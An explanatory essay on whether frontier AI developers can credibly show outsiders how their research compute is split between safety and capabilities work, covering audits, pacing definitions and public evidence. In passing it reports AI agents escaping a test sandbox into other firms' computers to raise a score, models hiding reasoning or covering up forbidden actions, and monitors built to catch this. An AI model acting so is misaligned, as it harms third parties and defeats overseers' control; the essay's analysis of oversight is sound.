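# Can frontier AI developers credibly show outsiders how their research effort is split?

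## What a developer would have to show, and to whom

Frontier developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Much of what their researchers do is capabilities research, which makes models able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. This includes training new models on very large numbers of AI chips, and running many smaller experiments to test training methods, model designs and data before the company commits to a large run. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause serious harm. For example, researchers study whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, or how to keep criminals from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers disagree about where safety research ends, and mixed-purpose work advances both aims.

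Outsiders know little about how frontier AI developers split their research effort. Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a report for the Associated Press, that information about AI and its risks has come mainly from the companies that build it. A developer could publish an allocation disclosure, a statement of what share of its computing went to each use, but it would be harder to give outsiders good reason to believe it.

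### Three ways to count research effort

Research effort can be measured in at least three ways: staff time, money and compute. Compute is the processing done by AI chips, usually counted in chip-hours. Research compute is the part used for research and development, including training, rather than for serving customers.

The choice of unit can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, who each cost $1 million a year, and spends $4 billion a year on research compute. Two hundred of the researchers work on safety, and they use 5 percent of the compute. Safety then gets 20 percent of the research effort measured in staff time, 5 percent measured in compute, and 8 percent measured in money ($200 million for staff and $200 million for compute, out of a total of $5 billion). All three figures are true, and the company would probably prefer to publish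 the 20 percent figure.

The share that goes to safety also depends on the denominator. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan bases a model of catastrophe risk on an illustrative developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety gets 5 percent of that developer's total compute but about 9 percent of its research compute. A team's share can also differ depending on whether it is measured in money or chip-hours, because a team that works mostly on older, cheaper chips has a larger share of the hours than of the spending.

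Most of the proposals from 2026 count compute. One reason is that compute leaves more physical traces than a researcher's working day. Another is that AI systems now do a growing part of the research, so a headcount reveals less about where the effort goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers attribute much of the speed-up to help from AI.

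A company can redirect its compute quickly. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in the registration statement for its stock offering, which Gan quotes. A share measured in one week, like Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, may therefore be a poor guide to the share for the whole year.

### What makes a claim credible

A developer's claim is credible when it would be difficult or risky to make if it were false. Any company can write in a blog post that a fifth of its research goes to safety, so a reader learns almost nothing from the statement, even if it is true. The claim would be more credible if faking it required the company to forge the records of thousands of machines and fool an auditor who can inspect them, or if the company would lose more from being caught than it could gain from lying. Honest developers can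 also benefit from such arrangements, because outsiders cannot otherwise distinguish them from dishonest ones.

Bringing in outside assessors is the obvious remedy, but one recent case suggests that they may be unable to publish much of their most informative evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. It covers the speed of Anthropic's research, but assessing how that research is split would raise similar difficulties. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it said was to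 protect information that could speed up other AI developers.

A reader of that assessment has better grounds for belief than a reader of a company blog post, but must trust METR's judgment on most of the evidence that mattered. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The reader also relies on METR's independence. According to Chan and Huamani, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

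An auditor of an allocation disclosure has to establish that everything the developer declares is true (correctness) and that the developer has left out nothing it should have declared (completeness). Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, and an auditor confirms that 20,000 of them did safety research all year. If the developer also rents 100,000 chips elsewhere and runs only capabilities experiments on them, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and the true safety share is 10 percent rather than 20 percent.

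The same division appears in Lifland's (2026) case for independently audited disclosures, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that there are no hidden uses beyond it. Completeness looks harder to check than correctness, because the developer's own records are a starting point for checking correctness but are of little help in finding what the developer chose to leave out. The undeclared work also doesn't have to run on the developer's own chips, since, as Lifland points out, a company could use another company's publicly available models for its own research.

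States have faced a similar problem under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no verification body. Its members have agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), about their biological facilities and programmes. These include biodefence programmes, whose research on protection can resemble work on weapons.

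### Why the split became an issue in 2026

Gan cites two forerunners of the newer proposals for a minimum safety share. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to a safety programme. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because the first is a share of compute and the second a share of money, a company could meet either standard without meeting the other.

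In 2026, people inside the companies began to ask for the means to slow down. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of the sealed system where a cybersecurity test was running and got into the computers of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on the test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development". In this debate, pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI.

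A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the count soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked for the option to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and did not specify what share of research should go to safety. Pachocki went further in remarks that Sloan quoted in *Pacing consensus* (2026), saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

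On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the OpenAI incident showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. It proposes three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and Anthropic adopted it on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek a worldwide agreement.

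Amodei argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. A company that slowed its releases but kept its researchers on capabilities would reduce the danger very little. Outsiders who wanted to know whether pacing was working would need to see how developers divided their research between alignment and capabilities, as well as how quickly they released models.

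Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the essay's attack on commercial racing but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Anthropic's position in the race is a good reason for outsiders to want figures they don't have to take from Anthropic, though it does not refute Amodei's argument.

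The White House partly addressed this the same month by brokering the Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan observes that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

### Who would use the number

Regulators could use an allocation disclosure most directly, because they could base a rule on it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as an example, that at least 70 percent of a developer's compute should serve outside customers and at least 25 percent should go to safety research done in the open. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. Safety would then take at least five sixths of the compute that did not serve customers, a far larger share than the third of research budgets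 urged in 2024.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes a ceiling on capabilities research. Its example is a developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent ceiling from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. Under either scheme, a difference of a few percentage points could determine whether a company had broken the law, so a regulator would need much more precise figures than a newspaper reader would.

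Rival developers would use the number to decide whether to slow down themselves. Their situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, because each may prefer that everybody slows but would fall behind by slowing alone. A company is more likely to hold back if it can see that its competitors are doing so. It would need the information promptly, since a year-old disclosure would not show what competitors are doing now. But rivals are also the readers from whom a developer most wants to hide detail, as the redactions in METR's assessment illustrate. A developer therefore has to reassure competitors about the totals without revealing how its research works.

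The general public could use the figure to test what companies claim about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measurements meant to give the public, third parties and governments a better view of the companies. Voters could hardly check the figure themselves, but they could compare it across companies and years, and ask their representatives to require a minimum if they thought it too low.

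Anthropic told prospective investors, in a passage that Gan quotes, that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Compute used for research earns nothing from customers today, so investors might see a large safety share as forgone income. Or they might see it as protection against an accident that would ruin the company.

Employees and recruits have some leverage because the companies compete for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own influence, so it may overstate the effect. If it is even partly right, a trustworthy figure for the share of research effort devoted to safety could influence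 where researchers choose to work. That influence would also give companies a motive to inflate the figure.

### What a larger safety share might buy

All of these uses suppose that the safety share makes some difference to the danger. Gan offers one way to put numbers on the connection. The model follows a single developer for 18 months, from the point at which AI can automate coding to the point at which it outperforms top experts. Compute doubles every six months. Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its monthly hazard is

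λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

where h is the danger of spending a month at a given level of capability, k is the danger of each further step up, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Hazard added up over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Safety compute builds up safety knowledge (S), with diminishing returns. Half of the learning comes from studying models the developer has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Timing also matters, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later.

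With the 50/5/45 split, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the developer shifts compute from customers to safety, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout, the probability falls to 58 percent. If it concentrates the extra safety work at the start, with the same total loss of service to customers, the probability falls to 51 percent. If the probability under the original split is 25 percent instead, concentrating the extra work at the start lowers it to 14 percent.

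Gan does not present these figures as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also published the proposals by Lifland and by Larsen and Dean. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the outset would lower the risk to 40 percent. The results depend heavily on that assumption. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, a safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the risk from 97.9 to 96.8 percent, which is too little to justify much regulatory effort. The model gives readers a strong reason to care about the safety share only if they already believe that safety research works fairly well.

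Gan's model also assumes that the uses of compute can be observed and the allocation enforced, so it does not address verification. In the main case, safety work does not advance capabilities. Gan also tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit spent on capabilities research. A regulator who fixes the shares without knowing about this spillover can end up with a risk 5.9 percentage points higher than a regulator who knows. Learning whether spillover is present would eliminate that worst-case loss, while learning whether safety research is weak would not change it.

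## Where safety research ends and capabilities research begins

Safety research can also advance capabilities, as in the spillover case that Gan models. The two categories overlap because safety research is defined by its purpose and capabilities research by its effect on models. Mixed-purpose work fits both definitions, much as biodefence research can also help someone who wants a weapon.

A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running an existing one, but Gan notes that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder. That requires knowing why the researchers ran the job and what they learned from it, which chip monitoring does not show.

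Safety research is also a mixture of activities. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual work on what alignment should mean and how to measure it, and direct work to make a particular AI system more aligned. Conceptual work done by people needs few chips, so it barely shows up in a count of compute, however valuable it is. Direct work is probably the hardest to separate from capabilities research, because the system is often a product that the company is also trying to improve in other ways.

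### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text. It then attempts tasks in a second stage, called reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The scores are often based on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and do what the user meant.

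Reinforcement learning makes models both safer and more capable. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's and other companies' models learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. A company's record of 10,000 chip-hours of this training doesn't show how many of those hours went to safety. There may be no true answer, since a single training run can teach all of these things together.

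Preference training with no other goal is also hard to classify as safety or capabilities research, because people tend to prefer answers from a more competent model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the distinction rather than argue about it. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues' main analysis covered 26 chat models and 12 capabilities benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and a model's position on it became its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark they then calculated, across the models,

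capabilities correlation = corr(capabilities score, safety benchmark score).

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100 percent if the two scores put the models in the same order and around zero if the orders are unrelated. They made the same comparison with each model's training compute, where they could find or estimate it.

Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capabilities. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations by criteria that imitate human preferences, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below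 40 percent as low. A developer could therefore expect to score higher on both tests by training a larger model on more data, and could advertise the result as progress on alignment.

Defenders of alignment research reply that a very capable system might still pursue the wrong goal, and that a model's capabilities are distinct from whether anyone can direct it. Critics answer that people like clever assistants, so training a model to please them amounts to training it to be clever. Ren and colleagues considered both kinds of argument and judged them a poor guide to which research is distinct from capabilities work. They proposed defining safety research as work towards goals that are measurably separate from general capabilities, and said that new safety benchmarks should report their correlation with capabilities.

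Their evidence concerns benchmarks rather than research projects. The models they compared differed greatly in size and training, so the correlations don't show how much any one preference-training project added to capabilities. A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant for safety. But the results weaken a developer's claim that a rising alignment score proves its safety research is working.

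Measuring safety was still a problem two years later. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI brought together nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups. Its account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes tests that gave models a fraction of the compute they have in real use, and benchmarks on which models had overtaken the experts who graded them. Separating safety from capabilities by measurement would be difficult while safety measurements are this unreliable.

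### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now prioritizes research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models. Someone who reads only the written reasoning could miss a plan to misbehave that a tool inspecting the model's internal activity might catch. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, such as when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

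*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards solving practical safety problems directly.

A tool that shows why a model deceived a user might also show why it fails at mathematics, and researchers have argued for years about how much this matters. In the comments under Soares (2023), *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, one person expected good interpretability tools to speed up capabilities research greatly, as debugging tools have done in other kinds of software. Another asked for an example of a major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and said the field had so far had almost no effect on capabilities. The example given in reply was Hyena Hierarchy, a model design meant to handle much longer texts, whose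 paper cited interpretability research, including Anthropic's.

A citation is weak evidence that the cited work was decisive, so the sceptic seems to have had the stronger argument in that exchange. But the 2023 record came from a field that mostly pursued long-term understanding. Some teams now diagnose faults in current models. This work is closer to ordinary debugging, and it may affect capabilities more than the older research did.

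### Evaluations and monitoring

Evaluations test what a model can do, or what it tends to do. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities: developing AI safely, judging how risky a given development is, and holding back when necessary. Evaluations mostly help with judging risk. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the model is as dangerous as before, but the company now knows not to release it without safeguards.

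Researchers also need tests of whether a new training method works. One measure, pretraining loss, shows how well a model compresses text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki has proposed also using it for safety, as a basis for limits that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Measuring loss therefore helps a developer both build stronger models and decide when to stop.

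Publishing an evaluation can spread ideas too. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that tests of GPT-4 by ARC Evals (now METR) might have inspired AutoGPT, an early program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. The commenter guessed that this sped up progress by a few weeks at most, because many others were building similar things. They thought the benefits of the tests were much larger.

Researchers who work on monitoring build systems, often AI models themselves, that watch AI agents and flag or stop harmful actions. Anthropic includes its ability to oversee and intervene in its agents' actions among the things the public should be able to track. Good monitoring makes the company more likely to notice an agent breaking its rules. The company may also hand more of its research to agents if it has good monitoring, which would speed up capabilities research.

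A monitor can require a large training effort of its own. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train a model on a large collection of experiments on another model. The new model would then be trained on oversight tasks whose answers researchers can verify, and learn to answer questions such as whether the other model has an objective it would not disclose. The purpose is safety, but much of the work is training a powerful model in a new way, and Steinhardt hopes the published plan will be a useful resource on how to train novel AI systems.

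It is also unclear whether running a monitor counts as research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 4 percent on other research, and another 4 percent on classifiers that check for misuse. The safety share of research compute is about 6 percent if the classifiers don't count as research and 11 percent if they count as safety research.

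### Two definitions written for pacing

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit the compute used to improve AI. They set three requirements for the definition. Sharply restricting the compute spent on capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress. This should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. The definition should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most classifications, even when they disagree about how much a particular activity helps capabilities.

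A definition that counted everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a more complicated one that keeps several categories of work out of the capabilities total:

- **Narrow safety activities.** Exempting these lets companies use the compute they may not spend on capabilities to improve safety. The requirement about redescribed work suggests why the exemption is a narrow one, since a company could fit a great deal of capabilities research into a broad one.
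- **External access.** When people outside the company can use its models, power is less concentrated and more people know what the models can do.
- **Narrow product development.** Westover and Sheffield hold this exemption less firmly. They suggest that regulators could drop it, or the one for narrow safety activities, if the definition proved too hard to apply.

When a project is hard to classify, one approach is to risk counting harmless work as capabilities research rather than risk exempting work that speeds up AI progress. Suppose a company may use 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research. If the regulator wrongly counts a safety project that uses 5 percent, the company has 10 percent left for real capabilities research, and progress slows more than the regulator intended. If the regulator wrongly exempts a capabilities project of the same size, the company can use 20 percent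 for capabilities research, a third more than the limit. The company can then seek exemptions for other capabilities projects, and the limit gradually stops working.

That preference makes sense for a ceiling on capabilities research, but it describes a company's work poorly. Anyone who treated the exempt safety work as the company's whole safety effort would underestimate that effort. Westover and Sheffield say they do not offer a perfect measure of which activities improve capabilities, because they consider the boundaries too fuzzy.

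They also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats work that uses very little compute. This is reasonable for most small jobs, but it could miss a low-compute experiment that produces a valuable idea. Lifland warns that if developers delay large training runs without slowing research on better methods, unused improvements will accumulate and could cause a burst of progress when the runs resume. Some of those improvements might come from experiments too small for anyone to bother classifying.

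Larsen and Dean's rule sounds simpler. They count compute as capabilities compute if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Their central examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally to support any of these. They also count compute used to serve customers if the company later trains on the results. In their example, including this compute raises the capabilities share from 64 to 66 percent of all compute.

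Taken literally, the rule would cover most of the interpretability, evaluation and monitoring work described above, because almost anything learned about a model can help improve it. The categories Larsen and Dean then define are more lenient. Research can count as non-capabilities work if it has minimal effect on capabilities, and internal use of models can count as safety work if it has no significant effect on capabilities. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't greatly advance capabilities with its exempt compute.

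The two proposals are closely related. They carry the same date, and Westover and Sheffield thank Larsen for comments on drafts. Larsen and Dean's rule requires judging a project's effects, and informed people can disagree widely about those, as the dispute over interpretability shows. Westover and Sheffield instead want a classification that experts can agree on without first settling the effects. This should produce fewer arguments, though it gives companies a reason to make capabilities projects look like an exempt kind of work.

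Larsen and Dean count the misclassification of capabilities work as safety research among the problems that worry them most, and say it can happen without explicit deception. If safety projects are exempt from a limit, a team that is short of compute has a strong incentive to look for safety benefits in its own work. Soares conceded in 2023 that some people who just want to do capabilities research will find a way to see it as relevant to alignment.

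### One ledger under three rules

A developer's safety share can depend heavily on how mixed work is counted. For example, a hypothetical developer uses 78 percent of its research compute in a year for work that only advances capabilities, 6 percent for narrowly safety work, and 16 percent for mixed-purpose work, such as interpretability tools that the training teams also use. Its safety share is 6 percent if mixed work counts as capabilities, 14 percent if half of it counts as safety, and 22 percent if all of it does.

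The rule also determines which labels the developer would most like to change. The last two columns of the table show what happens if it relabels 8 units of work without changing what its chips do.

| How mixed work counts | Original safety share | 8 units relabelled from capabilities to mixed | 8 units relabelled from mixed to narrow safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| As capabilities | 6% | 6% | 14% |
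| Half as safety | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| As safety | 22% | 30% | 22% |

If mixed work counts as capabilities research, a developer gains nothing by calling ordinary capabilities research mixed, but it can more than double its safety share by calling half of its mixed work narrow safety research. If mixed work counts as safety research, the developer is tempted to find some safety benefit in ordinary capabilities research. This is probably easier, because there is so much more of that research to choose from. Counting mixed work as half safety and half capabilities leaves both temptations in place but halves the gain from each.

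In Gan's spillover case, a unit of safety compute keeps its full value for safety and also advances capabilities. Counting it as half safety and half capabilities would be inaccurate, as would any other split that adds up to one, because more benefit for one purpose doesn't mean less for the other.

A developer could publish all three amounts and let readers choose which rule to apply. Readers would still depend on the developer's judgment about which projects belonged in which group. But they could see how much of the safety share came from mixed work, which they can't tell from a single percentage such as Anthropic's estimate of about 6 percent.

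### Would a strict rule discourage useful work?

If mixed work counts as capabilities research, companies may do less of it, including some that may be very good for safety. One commenter on Soares's post argued that the goal should be to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and that a good deal of research does so while advancing both. Another thought that separating the two would confine researchers to approaches too narrow to matter if powerful AI arrived soon. Soares addressed his request to people who push capabilities forward for their own sake, not to alignment researchers whose work occasionally has that side effect.

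A strict rule still allows mixed work. Suppose the developer in the example, which now does 94 units of capabilities research as the strict rule counts it, were limited to 30. It could keep all 16 units of mixed work and have 14 left for other capabilities research. A mixed project would use as much of the limit as a pure capabilities project of the same size but would also benefit safety, so a company that cared about safety would have a reason to prefer it. If mixed work were exempt, the company could relabel its capabilities projects as mixed and continue them.

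The strict rule also has an advantage when a regulator sets a minimum safety share instead of a ceiling on capabilities research. In Gan's model, fixing a share in advance has drawbacks mainly when there is spillover, and a minimum that companies could meet only with narrow safety work would allow less spillover. If mixed work also counted, a company might speed up its capabilities research while meeting the minimum.

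This reply is less convincing when the limit is tight and the company is afraid of falling behind. The 16 units of mixed work would take up more than half of the 30-unit limit, and each unit would displace work that might advance capabilities faster. Managers under pressure from competitors might well cut the mixed work first. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety activities as a way to make their definition easier to apply, but that would make the problem worse because all safety research would then compete for the same limited compute. A regulator could instead exempt mixed projects that seemed especially valuable for safety, but it would then have to judge each project's effect on capabilities.

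## What outsiders can estimate without the developer's help

To apply any of these rules, an outsider needs to know what research a developer is doing, but can see only parts of it. Researchers publish papers, recruiters advertise jobs, companies that sell shares to the public file accounts, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Outsiders have used this evidence to estimate how much research goes to safety, or at least how much research is done in total.

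### Publications

Counting publications is the easiest method. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index of publications. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while DeepMind's index starts in 2023. The author gave the titles to Google's language model Gemini, which estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a publication as safety research if its safety probability was at least one half.

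The author then used a regression for each company to estimate how the chance that a new publication was about safety had changed over time. This gave each company a curve with 90 percent confidence intervals rather than a single percentage. OpenAI's safety share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's clearly fell. The author called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise, and thought that people judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

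The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year. If three of the six posts in a year are about safety, a simple 90 percent interval for the underlying share runs from about 16 to 84 percent. The regression narrows this interval by also using neighbouring years, which assumes that the share changes gradually. Even so, the companies' intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the data can't support a confident ranking.

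The three companies' publications also differ in kind. A paper in DeepMind's index has to meet different criteria from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to post less readily than Anthropic. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its most capable language models, which lowers its safety share. The count left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results, which lowers Anthropic's safety share. Each item counts once, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year.

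A more serious problem is that developers choose what to publish. They have good reason to hide capabilities research from competitors, but less reason to hide safety research, which may also improve their reputation. Let s be the true safety share of a developer's research, and suppose that all the rest is capabilities research. If the developer publishes a fraction p of its safety work and a fraction q of its capabilities work, the share that outsiders see is

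visible share = sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

Suppose s is 6 percent, p is 80 percent and q is 10 percent. Of every 100 units of research, 6 are safety work and 94 are capabilities work. The developer publishes 4.8 units of safety work and 9.4 of capabilities work, so the visible safety share is 4.8 out of 14.2, or about 34 percent. Only s comes from a published figure, Anthropic's estimate for one week. The values of p and q are invented, since nobody outside a company knows how much research it holds back.

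Readers can calculate the true share from the visible share if they also know the ratio of p to q, but the result depends heavily on that ratio. If the visible share is 34 percent, the true share is also 34 percent when the developer publishes both kinds of work equally readily. It is 20 percent when the developer publishes safety work twice as readily, 6 percent when eight times as readily, and 2.5 percent when twenty times as readily.

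Trends in the visible safety share are no more reliable. If the developer in the example starts publishing 20 percent of its capabilities work instead of 10, its visible safety share drops from 34 to 20 percent, though its research hasn't changed. This may be part of what happened at Anthropic. The study's author suggests that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may simply have become more vocal. If the developer instead becomes more secretive and publishes only 5 percent of its capabilities work, its visible safety share rises to 51 percent. The fraction of safety work that gets published can vary too. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the author that they found it harder to get permission to publish.

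The author proposes counting preprints (papers posted before formal review) instead of blog posts. This would cover more companies and make the counted items more alike, but it would still miss capabilities research that companies keep secret.

Papers are also a poor guide to compute. To estimate the safety share of compute, a reader would have to treat p and q as papers per chip-hour rather than the fraction of work published. Conceptual safety research needs very few chips, so the ratio of p to q could be far higher than eight.

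### Staff and job advertisements

Employees are harder to hide than unpublished experiments because many describe their jobs in public. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staffing at the leading companies and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

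Mentat objects that the count has no clear definition of safety work. Someone who spends half the week on a monitoring tool could count as one person, half a person or nobody. The denominator matters at least as much, because the 11,000 are the companies' whole workforce, including people who sell products or negotiate leases. If a third of them were researchers, which is a guess for illustration, the 373 people would make up about 10 percent of research staff. Neither percentage measures how many chips those people could use.

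Job advertisements are easier to collect and show where a company wants to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, examined openings in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, having grown over a year from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research's share of the listings could therefore have fallen without either company hiring fewer researchers.

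The research category includes both safety and capabilities, and it contains few openings. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were about 3 percent of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings overall and about 50 in research. A few new listings for one safety team could noticeably change any safety share calculated from those 50. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings might already be large or might not exist yet.

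*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* treats job postings as statements about a company's priorities. They are most useful as clues to new projects. For example, Denain and Hutcheson inferred from 15 openings that OpenAI was developing a portable device with a camera, and found that Anthropic was hiring people to build simulated tasks for training new capabilities. A company founding a large safety team would probably leave similar clues. But advertising a job costs almost nothing, so a developer that wanted to look committed to safety could post several openings and fill none of them.

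Different kinds of public evidence can also suggest different trends. In 2025, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and runs a job board, reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The count of publications shows the safety share of OpenAI's papers rising over the years up to 2025. Both may be right, because papers appear long after the hiring that led to them, and 80,000 Hours notes that employers often don't advertise roles for very experienced people. An outsider with only these two sources couldn't tell whether OpenAI was doing more safety research or less.

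### Financial filings

Companies that offer shares to the public have to publish accounts and face legal penalties if the accounts are false, so these figures are more trustworthy than most of what outsiders can find. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, put its compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone.

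That expense is a single sum. An hour on a rented chip costs the same whether the chip is used to answer a customer's question, train the next model or test whether the current one lies. Anthropic must know much more. Forlini describes software that the company spent years building, which decides which jobs run on which chips across several cloud providers. The prospectus also warns that those providers, which include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, could learn about Anthropic's compute needs and use that to compete with it. So some of Anthropic's rivals may already know more about its computing than the public does.

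The front of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This commitment could influence how the directors spend money, but it doesn't specify an amount for safety research.

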